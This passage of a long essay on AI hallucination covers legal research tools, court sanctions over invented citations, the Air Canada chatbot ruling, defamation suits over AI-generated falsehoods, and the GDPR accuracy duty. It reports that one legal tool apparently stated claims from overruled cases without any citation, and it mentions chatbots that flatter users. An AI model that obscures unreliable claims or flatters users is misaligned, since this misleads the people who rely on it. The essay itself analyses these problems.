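All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a search engine. But Ask Practical Law AI did so mostly because it left questions without a full answer. When the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so it had more chances to make a mistake and its users had more to check.

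The tools failed for different reasons. Magesh and colleagues traced 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations at least partly to poor retrieval, such as finding a source on "moral turpitude" when the question was about the "moral wrong doctrine". In Westlaw's tool, 61% of hallucinations involved reasoning errors, often about documents that looked relevant.

### How the vendors replied

The May 2024 version of the study did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers had tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practice guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. A company spokesperson complained in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that this kind of legal research was "not its intended use" and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment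 Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that Dahn's "nearly zero" remark had been about AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and when the researchers ran their questions on that tool in late May, it had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools tested.

Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. It had used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suggested that the Stanford question set included types of question its customers rarely ask.

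The 90% and the 42% aren't directly comparable, because the Stanford figure leaves out incomplete answers. A fairer comparison is between the 33% of answers that were hallucinated and the roughly 10% that the company's figure leaves for errors of every kind. With 202 questions, chance could move the Stanford rate by six or seven points, too little to close the gap. Unusual questions don't explain the gap well either, since accuracy was highest on the false-premise questions and lower on the kinds that lawyers ask in practice. However, Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, and they don't present their rates as estimates for everyday use. Their results do show that searching had not solved the problem, contrary to what the advertising had implied.

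LexisNexis replied in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that it promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucination. Even that promise may have been too strong, since Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report of Lexis+ AI citing cases from 2025. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, compared vendors' past and present marketing and found that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

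### A real case cited for the opposite of what it held

One of the Westlaw errors concerned *Robers v. United States*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision. The tool cited the case for the claim that a lender's receipt of the collateral behind a fraudulent loan counts as a return of "any part" of the loan money. The Court had held the opposite, because the phrase refers to the property the banks lost, which was the money and not the collateral.

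Suppose a lawyer defending a borrower in a fraud case wants to use that sentence to reduce what the client must repay. The lawyer could make several checks before filing:

1. Look up the case name. *Robers* exists, and the citation is correct.
2. Check whether a later court has overruled it. This doesn't help, because the case is sound and only the description of it is wrong.
3. Search the opinion for the words "any part". They are there.
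4. Read the passage. This reveals the error, provided that the lawyer reads far enough to see which way the Court decided.

An invented case would have failed at step 1, within seconds. Magesh and colleagues therefore consider errors like the one about *Robers* potentially more dangerous than invented cases. Dahn (2024) is less worried, arguing in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer does little harm, because researchers notice it when they read the case. But the *Robers* sentence was itself wrong, and Dahn accepts that wholly wrong answers are more of a problem. Both sides agree that lawyers have to read the source, and they disagree largely about whether lawyers will do so.

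Sometimes the tool makes its answers harder to check. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool state rules from overruled cases without any citation. They suspect it added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, the claims most likely to be false would be the ones with no source to check.

A Delaware case shows how such errors can survive after someone has found them. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees. In January 2026, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted that an AI tool had helped revise the brief and filed a corrected version the next day. The cases the brief cited were real, but its descriptions of them were false, and the correction removed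 the quotation marks without changing those descriptions.

### From *Mata v. Avianca* to more than 2,300 decisions

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of this kind, Judge P. Kevin Castel in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Castel attached one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to the ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis both briefly loaded the full text of Varghese into their databases, with links to other invented cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). For a few days, a tool that searched those databases could have retrieved it as if it were genuine. The companies removed the text and now put warnings on decisions that discuss invented authorities.

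Since April 2025, Charlotin has kept a database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held 712 decisions in late December 2025. By 9 June 2026 it held 1,598 worldwide, according to American Legal Blogger (2026). UNC Law Library puts the American total at 1,058 at the start of June.

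*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), published on 23 November, puts the latest worldwide count at 2,334 cases. It also reports that quarterly numbers have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

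Some of the fall may be due to delayed reporting. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. The database held only 712 of those at the end of December, so Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 of them later. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

The count also depends on which errors people notice. A judge's clerk can discover an invented case by looking it up, but a misdescribed real case may go unnoticed. The count could fall because tools invent fewer cases, even if they misdescribe real ones as often as before. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which said in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes or statements of law".

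Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's 1,492 American entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Only 117 of the lawyers' entries identify the tool. About half of those name ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis.

Most penalties are modest. Only 158 of the 587 entries involving lawyers include a sum of money, which may be a penalty, an award of the other side's legal fees, or both. The median is $3,000, and the largest is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in Oregon. The lawyers there had deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law that depended on them, and the court called this a coverup.

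A few lawyers have been suspended from practice. A Colorado lawyer who blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which 90 days took effect. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and barred them from practising before it for six months. The court said an early admission might have led to a lighter penalty.

### Why the lawyer has to check

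American courts have mostly dealt with these errors through duties that lawyers already had. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure and its state equivalents, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for its contents. Professional rules also require lawyers to be competent and to supervise the assistance they use. The duty to verify applies wherever an error came from. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer who wrote it denied that AI had written the section, and the court never determined how the cases got there. It still referred the lawyer for possible discipline and said that lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI (Newsroom America, *THE CAT ANOMALY #22*, 2026).

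A lawyer who uses a reputable product still has the same duty. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), where a lawyer had used CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers".

Delegating the check doesn't shift responsibility for it either. Rollo, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had given the checking in *Leiske* to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities. Brinsa recounts that the court ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally but did not penalise the firm, because the firm had a written AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

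Under this approach, nobody has to prove that a tool is free of errors. Courts hold the lawyer who signs the brief responsible for catching them. That lawyer has legal training and usually has access to the cases, although the vendor may know more about how often its product fails.

Lawyers can judge how much checking a tool needs only if they know how it works and how often it is wrong, and Magesh and colleagues found that no legal AI company had given them this information. Brinsa reports in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that a lawyer for the insurer State Farm thought the firm's AI platform was connected to its Westlaw subscription and checked citations automatically. Neither was true, and invented authorities ended up in eight filings.

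The duty also works less well for people without lawyers, who account for about 60% of the American entries. They are responsible for what they file, but many have neither the training to interpret a case nor a subscription to a research service. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project for checking AI output against court records. These tools make it much easier to find out whether a case exists, but understanding what it decided is still difficult for a layperson.

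In January 2026, New York judge Linda Kevins warned that missed errors also waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

### No credit for work with a material hallucination

The products in the Stanford test have changed since 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the researchers finished testing the old one. Results from later tests of other systems are mixed. In HalluHard, a benchmark of long cited answers, about a third of the legal claims from two leading models of late 2025 failed even with web search. That rate is per claim and the Stanford rates are per response, so we can't infer a trend from them.

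A late 2026 benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, tests a different part of legal work. An AI agent receives a client's documents and has to produce a finished piece of work. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* describes an example in which the agent reviews contracts for a $458 million acquisition and drafts a memo for the deal team and the board. Graders assess the memo on 57 criteria. A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion.

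Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks in 24 areas of practice and adds a check for hallucinations against the documents supplied. Three AI models act as judges. Any material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, reduces the task's score to zero. Minor errors unlikely to affect the legal interpretation don't count. This partly answers Reiter's objection that yes-or-no labels treat trivial and harmful mistakes alike.

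The table shows selected results from early December 2026.

| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max setting (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max setting (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Muse Spark met more of the criteria than Astra for Law did, but it made 56 times as many material hallucinations and its score was less than half as high. A typical memo from it would give a partner nearly everything the client had asked for, along with one or two serious falsehoods.

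Astra for Law made about one material hallucination in every 33 tasks, so the no-credit rule can have lowered its score by at most about three percentage points. It failed most of its tasks because it missed at least one criterion. The low hallucination rate is good evidence that a system can write long legal documents with few material hallucinations when it is given the file. It is much weaker evidence about legal research, where the system must also find the right cases and determine whether they are still good law.

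The no-credit rule resembles an error penalty but doesn't always encourage caution. Suppose a criterion requires a memo to give the notice period in a contract, and the model is unsure what it is. The memo scores zero whether the model omits the period or gets it wrong, so the model loses nothing by guessing. The rule discourages doubtful claims only where no criterion requires them. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "near-pass" rate, which tolerates one or two missed criteria but no material hallucinations. On that measure, omitting the notice period is often the better choice, as it usually would be for a lawyer who can ask a colleague to find the period.

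Courts are more forgiving of a flawed filing than of the lawyer who submitted it. In Nebraska, the court struck the invented citations from the brief, along with the arguments attached to them. The plaintiffs in *Leiske* won their fee dispute despite the misdescribed cases, but their lawyer still had to pay.

### Checking time and time saved

Dahn argues that "even when errors get reduced to just 1%", lawyers will still have to check every answer, because nobody knows in advance which one is wrong. Magesh and colleagues say that lawyers must either verify every proposition and citation by hand, which undercuts the promised efficiency of AI, or skip the checks and neglect their duties. Dahn replies that the tool is still worth having if it shortens the whole process or finds points that a lawyer would have missed, and reports that customers say it "saves hours", though this is testimony from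 satisfied customers rather than a measurement.

A legal research tool saves less time when the lawyer has to check material they wouldn't otherwise have read. Suppose a memo takes five hours without AI, with two hours to find the cases, two to read them and one to write. A tool that finds the right cases and drafts the memo in a few minutes can save nearly three hours. The lawyer still has to read the cases, but a careful lawyer would have done that anyway. If the tool adds 12 claims that the memo didn't need, and each takes ten minutes to check, the saving falls to about one hour, so a shorter answer can be more valuable to a lawyer than a thorough one.

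Lawyers who don't read the cases save two more hours per memo, and fines alone are unlikely to deter them. A lawyer who files 200 such memos a year with the court, each with a 1% chance of a serious error, can expect two errors. Even if the court caught both and imposed the median fine of $3,000 for each, the lawyer would pay $6,000 in total, or $15 for each of the 400 hours saved. The stronger reasons to read the cases are the harm to clients and the risk of suspension.

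People also check less when nobody is looking for mistakes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites March 2026 research in which the main reason service workers failed to validate AI output was that no one was paying attention to the errors. In litigation, the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look for errors, but a letter of advice to a client has no such reader, and its errors seldom reach Charlotin's database.

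Vendors could take over some of the checking. A program can confirm that every cited case exists and compare every quotation with the text of the opinion, so lawyers can reasonably expect a legal research tool to eliminate both kinds of error before they see the answer. Someone still has to read a case to decide whether it supports a claim. An automatic comparison would have caught the invented quotations in *Leiske v. Kidd*, but it would not have flagged the corrected brief, which kept the invented wording and removed the quotation marks.

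## Search engines and company chatbots that answer the public

Someone who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds has no duty to check the answer, unlike a lawyer, who risks a fine for filing a false answer and so has a reason to read the cases first. A search engine's error may also harm someone other than the person who asked. If a summary at the top of Google's results wrongly connects a builder with fraud, the customer hires someone else, and the builder may never find out why.

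### How often the public gets a wrong answer

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. They graded about 3,000 answers in 14 languages and found a significant problem in 45% of them. That figure includes true statements with a missing or wrong attribution, so it is not a rate of factual error. Serious sourcing faults affected 31% of answers and account for much of Gemini's unusually high rate of 76%. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts, affected 20%. One ChatGPT answer named Francis as the current pope after his death.

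Broadcasters compete with these assistants for an audience, so they aren't neutral judges. The answers also date from mid-2025. A BBC test published in February 2025 found significant problems in 51% of answers, but it covered one broadcaster in one language, so the fall to 45% in the larger study is not a reliable measure of progress. When the larger study appeared, Reuters noted that OpenAI and Microsoft had previously said they were working on hallucinations, and that Google invited feedback on Gemini.

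NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, published in November 2026, described a more recent test commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, seven chatbots gave wrong or outdated answers to 14% of practical questions about voting. If errors were independent, a voter who asked five questions would have had a 53% chance of getting at least one bad answer. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged 7% or 8%, so a voter's risk depended heavily on which chatbot they used.

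Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Abstention is easy to justify for questions about voting rules. A voter who turns up a day late can't undo the mistake, and an official page has the current deadline, so a chatbot that gave only the link would be almost as useful as one that answered.

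There is less evidence about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* cites a May 2026 preprint that found 11% of 98,020 claims in the summaries unsupported. Some of the unsupported claims may be true.

### Air Canada's refund advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

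Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, and that its contract terms protected it, though it didn't supply those terms. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called the first argument "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He wrote that the chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the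 airline is responsible for everything on the site.

To succeed in a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. The link to the right page was relevant to whether the reliance was reasonable. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't, or should have to check one against the other.

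The award was C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The arithmetic contains two slips of $10, both in the airline's favour. On the fares and taxes that the decision lists, the damages should have been $670.88.)

The case may not involve hallucination, though commentators often cite it as an example. The exchange took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. The advice could have been a fixed reply that an employee wrote. Rivers's reasoning would apply either way, since it makes no difference whether the information comes from a chatbot or a static page.

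The standard was reasonable care, so in principle a company can give a wrong answer and still win. Rivers didn't have to decide how much testing would have been enough, because Air Canada offered no evidence that it had done any. A firm that had checked its chatbot against every fare rule, and corrected it after the first complaint, would have had a much better defence. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts.

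I doubt that awards of this size give companies much reason to take care. Moffatt spent three months writing emails and then argued the case without a lawyer to recover about $650. If one misled customer in fifty did the same, the airline's expected bill would be about $16 per error, while each customer would lose $650. A regulator that could fine a company for a pattern of wrong advice would bring that bill closer to what customers lose.

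### False statements about people and firms

Moffatt asked a chatbot a question and was misled by the answer. In defamation, the victim is the person a false statement is about, and the case depends on how other people would understand the statement. American law requires more of public figures, who must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A program has no knowledge of this kind, so the plaintiff has to show what people at the company knew.

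OpenAI won the first major American defamation decision over a chatbot's hallucination. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary falsely described the suit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2025), Riehl knew that such systems hallucinate, had seen several of OpenAI's disclaimers and was suspicious of the claim.

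Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, before any trial. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that Cason first found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the order's discussion of repeated warnings that ChatGPT "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information". Cason also took into account that Riehl himself did not believe the output, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). The ABA Journal reported that she found neither negligence nor actual malice.

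The warnings therefore helped OpenAI in a case where the only reader was a professional who had seen them and didn't believe the claim. Most people who read a search summary don't fit that description.

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, says its customers believed false claims about it in Google's AI Overviews. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and that former customers blamed Google searches. AI Overviews had linked the firm to a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other companies in the solar business, but the government had never sued Wolf River. According to Wolf River's complaint, none of the pages that Google cited contained the accusation.

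The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes one customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive said the claims were false. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. No court has tested those figures. According to the post, the case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court, without ruling on the libel claim, because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court.

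Google has also relied on warnings. Mealey's' *Google* (2026) reports that in January the company told a federal judge in Illinois that the disclaimers on AI Overviews would keep ordinary users from taking them as fact. In September an Illinois federal judge, Thomas Durkin, let part of a defamation suit against Google go ahead. The suit was brought by James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) says AI Overviews allegedly described Keene as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and attributed the sentence to a Wikipedia article that said no such thing. The amended complaint, filed on 14 October, alleges that false claims continued until late September 2026, long after Keene had told Google about them.

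A Delaware court has explained why *Walters* doesn't settle such cases at an early stage. The activist Robert Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements from its AI products, including invented criminal convictions. In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Cason had ruled in *Walters* after both sides had gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and believed, but Adams had no evidence of which disclaimers Google showed to whom. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

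Starbuck also says that Google's legal department received two written complaints before any of the 22 statements appeared. This may be the more important difference, because a company that has been told about a falsehood and does nothing looks reckless in a way that OpenAI did not. The lawsuit is weaker where it relies on an "admission" by Google's AI that it had shown false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, a number that may well be another hallucination. Adams accepted it for now because at this stage a claim only has to be possible, not probable.

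### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The strictest decision so far comes from Germany, where the Munich regional court granted two related publishing companies an interim injunction against Google on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). When a user typed the main publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices. It also linked the publisher to other firms associated with subscription traps, and ended with advice for victims.

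None of the linked pages made that connection. The first cited source was a law firm's warning about a different business. The publishers complained on 2 February by letter and email, and then, at Google's request, through an online form. Eight days later, a search still produced much the same text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

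German courts had previously protected search engines, which had to act only once someone told them of an obvious violation. The Munich judges gave several reasons for treating AI Overviews differently:

- An ordinary results page lists what others have written. The overview used its own words and structure, and contained claims that no source had made.
- A search engine can't easily investigate strangers' websites, but Google can compare its own summary with the pages behind it.
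- People need search results to find their way around the internet. They can manage without the overview.
- The victim would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the authors of the linked pages never made the accusation.

Google argued that users can follow the links and know that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement elsewhere doesn't excuse whoever made it. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can defame someone even if the article inside corrects it. This overview was self-contained and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Google can't easily promote a summary as a way to save time and also defend it by saying that sensible people will verify it.

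Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability unusual. The theory is narrower than some headlines suggested. An injunction of this kind doesn't require fault. It orders Google to stop making particular statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but it awards no damages and doesn't require every overview to be true. The court granted eight of the ten prohibitions the main publisher requested. Because the publishers had complained, the court didn't decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains.

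The ruling isn't final. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google would appeal, and quoted its statement that "the vast majority" of overviews are accurate. That may be true, but it doesn't help a firm that is the subject of an inaccurate one. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) notes that Google also repeated the argument the court had just rejected, that people can "dig deeper and verify".

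### The right to accurate personal data

The publishers couldn't use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, because it protects only natural persons, but it gives individuals another route. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Whoever processes the data must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccuracies without delay, taking into account the purpose of the processing. A person can also demand a correction without showing damage to their reputation.

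The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested this in two complaints against OpenAI. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person too. The second, in March 2025, came from a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer falsely said he had murdered two of his sons, but correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. OpenAI said that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that web search had since made it more accurate.

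A disclaimer leaves the false birthday uncorrected and almost certainly doesn't satisfy Article 5(1)(d). The European Data Protection Board coordinates the national authorities. In May 2024, its ChatGPT taskforce reported that telling users that output may be false helps to meet the separate duty of transparency but isn't enough to comply with the accuracy principle.

Filtering is harder to assess because it depends on whether the model itself stores personal data. noyb argues that it does, and that a filter only hides false data the company continues to process. Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so a person's rights apply to the system's inputs and outputs. On that view, a filter that reliably stops the false statement could be enough.

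Crude filters work badly. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its reply when it reached certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as going to prison for bribery. Blocking a name removes true information along with the false, and affects everyone else with the same name.

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, which is a better remedy than correcting its parameters or blocking the name. A system that declined to give the public figure's birthday but still answered other questions would not give a false date. This would solve the complainant's problem, though it might not satisfy noyb's reading of the law.

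### What a duty of accuracy leaves out

Zihao Li, Weiwei Yi and Jiahong Chen argue in *Accuracy Paradox in Large Language Models* (2025) that European rules rely too much on accuracy. A chatbot can cause harm without saying anything false, by flattering a user's existing opinion, presenting a disputed view as a consensus, or giving millions of people the same framing of a question. A regulator that checks only facts will miss these harms. The three also argue that emphasizing accuracy can backfire, because answers that look accurate encourage passive trust.

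Making a chatbot more accurate can mislead more people if readers check its answers much less as a result. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and readers check half of its answers and catch every error in those. Then 5% of its answers mislead someone. If the developer cuts errors to 6% but readers stop checking, the share that mislead rises to 6%. If the developer cuts errors to 2%, readers are better off even if nobody checks. This is a reason to worry about modest improvements that greatly increase trust, not about accuracy itself.

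The case for a strict duty is that courts can apply it. A judge can compare an overview with its sources to see whether they contain the accusation, as the Munich court did, but would struggle to decide whether a chatbot has narrowed the range of public opinion. The statements at issue in Minnesota, Illinois and Munich were also plain falsehoods about identifiable people or firms. Li, Yi and Chen give good reasons to add other duties, such as limits on manipulation, but they don't show that a firm wrongly called a fraud should have a weaker claim.

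### No error, reasonable care or a warning

A warning is a sufficient safeguard only if readers can act on it. The usual notice under every answer gives them little to act on, because it doesn't show which answers are doubtful. It can make a journalist like Riehl more cautious, but it does little for a customer who sees an accusation once and chooses another installer, and nothing for the installer, who never agreed to take the risk.

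Reasonable care is a suitable standard for a company chatbot that answers questions about the company's own rules. The company wrote the rules, has every relevant document and can test the chatbot's answers against them. It can also have the chatbot quote the refund policy word for word, which avoids the kind of contradiction that misled Moffatt. If a customer still relies on a wrong answer, the company should honour it or pay the difference, because it chose to use the chatbot and can spread the cost over all its customers.

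The error penalty from the earlier sections suggests a high threshold for damaging claims about a named person or firm. Suppose a true warning about a dishonest installer saves a homeowner $10,000, and a false one costs an honest installer $90,000. Then $L = 9$, and a search engine should publish the warning only if it is more than 90% likely to be true. The user benefits from a true warning, but the installer bears the loss from a false one, so neither the user nor Google has much reason to apply that threshold unless the law makes Google pay for the loss.

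The best argument against strict liability is that it might lead Google to withhold true warnings about real scams. But readers lose unusually little when Google shows no overview, because the ordinary results remain on the page. They can still open the attorney general's press release and see which companies it names.

The Munich court had in mind a check that compares the summary with its sources. That check is also imperfect, since the automatic judges in FACTS Grounding missed errors and raised false alarms. Frequent false alarms would be a serious drawback in a summarising tool. But for accusations of crime or fraud, a false alarm only means showing links instead of a summary, so Google could set the check very strictly.

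Even then some false accusations would get through. A company could meet a duty never to publish one only by switching the feature off for every query about a person or a business. A duty not to repeat one after a specific complaint is much more realistic, although blocking one sentence won't prevent a system that writes a new answer each time from repeating the claim in different words. In the Munich case, Google's later overviews did distinguish the publisher from the dubious firm. If Keene's allegations are correct, Google had more than a year to do the same for one man's name.

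## Fiction, brainstorming and scientific conjecture

A search summary that wrongly accuses a real builder of fraud contains a factual error, but the same accusation against an invented builder in a crime novel is part of the plot and harms nobody. Some researchers conclude from cases like the novel that hallucination is a useful feature of language models as well as a fault. A model that could only repeat established facts could not write the novel or propose an explanation for a puzzling experiment.

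People often want a model to make things up, but they still don't want it to present falsehoods as facts. A novelist might ask a model to invent a fraud, then ask how long prison sentences for fraud usually are. An invented answer to the second question would be as unwelcome as it would be anywhere else.

### Invention that both sides recognise

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules that separate fiction from false claims. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a user writing a satirical article about the economy asks for made-up government statistics. The approved reply attributes an unemployment rate of 2.3% to the Ministry of Finance and offers more "fictional figures". OpenAI doesn't count this as lying, because the user has no reasonable expectation that the figures are true.

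*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent document, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, in which the model puts a claim forward as true. The rules don't apply to performative assertions, which both the model and the user know are not a direct expression of the model's own views. Brainstorming, persuasive essays and role-play can all be performative.

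Neither company allows its models to tell comforting falsehoods. In OpenAI's example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will forgive them, and the model may not promise that she will. Good intentions therefore don't justify a false statement, and the exception for fiction depends on both sides understanding that it is fiction.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules differ on how far a business that builds on their models can override them. OpenAI treats honesty as a default that explicit instructions can change, though it warns that using its models to mislead others may break its usage policies. Anthropic lets a business give Claude a different name and personality, but does not let the business use Claude to give users false information that could deceive them.

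OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision added principles for teenage users, which rule out some violent and sexualised role-play. The August 2026 revision clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI announced no change to its position on satire. Both companies' documents describe how models are meant to behave, which is not evidence that they always behave that way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec a framework for how the company wants its models to behave.

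Both rules also mainly concern the person using the model. Someone who sees the 2.3% figure in a screenshot, without the article around it, never agreed to read satire. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts a false statement made as a joke only if it is harmless and the truth comes out within a few minutes. Written fiction can't meet the second condition, because a passage may circulate for years without its label.

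Brainstorming is harder to classify than fiction because a single suggestion can mix invention with fact. Suppose a model proposes a café that sells food close to its expiry date, "as three cafés in Copenhagen already do". The proposal can't be a factual error because it is only an idea, but the claim about Copenhagen could be false, and someone might invest money because of it. A model asked for ideas should therefore not invent evidence for them.

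### A letter in a historical novel

Suppose a novelist asks a model for a scene set in 1843, in which the mathematician Ada Lovelace receives a letter from the inventor Charles Babbage. In the model's version of the letter, Babbage admits to burning one of her drafts. Nothing has gone wrong so far, because the novelist wanted an invented letter and the scene isn't presented as history.

The novelist likes the letter and asks whether it is real. The question is sincere, so the answer has to be true. A good reply would be that the model wrote the letter for the scene and doesn't know of a real one in which Babbage confesses to this, although many of the pair's letters survive. If the model answers that the letter is in the British Library, that falsehood could end up in the author's note and later in a biography.

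A vaguer reply, that the letter "draws on their correspondence", might be literally true, but it would mislead the novelist. Anthropic's rules also forbid misleading people through implication or technically true statements.

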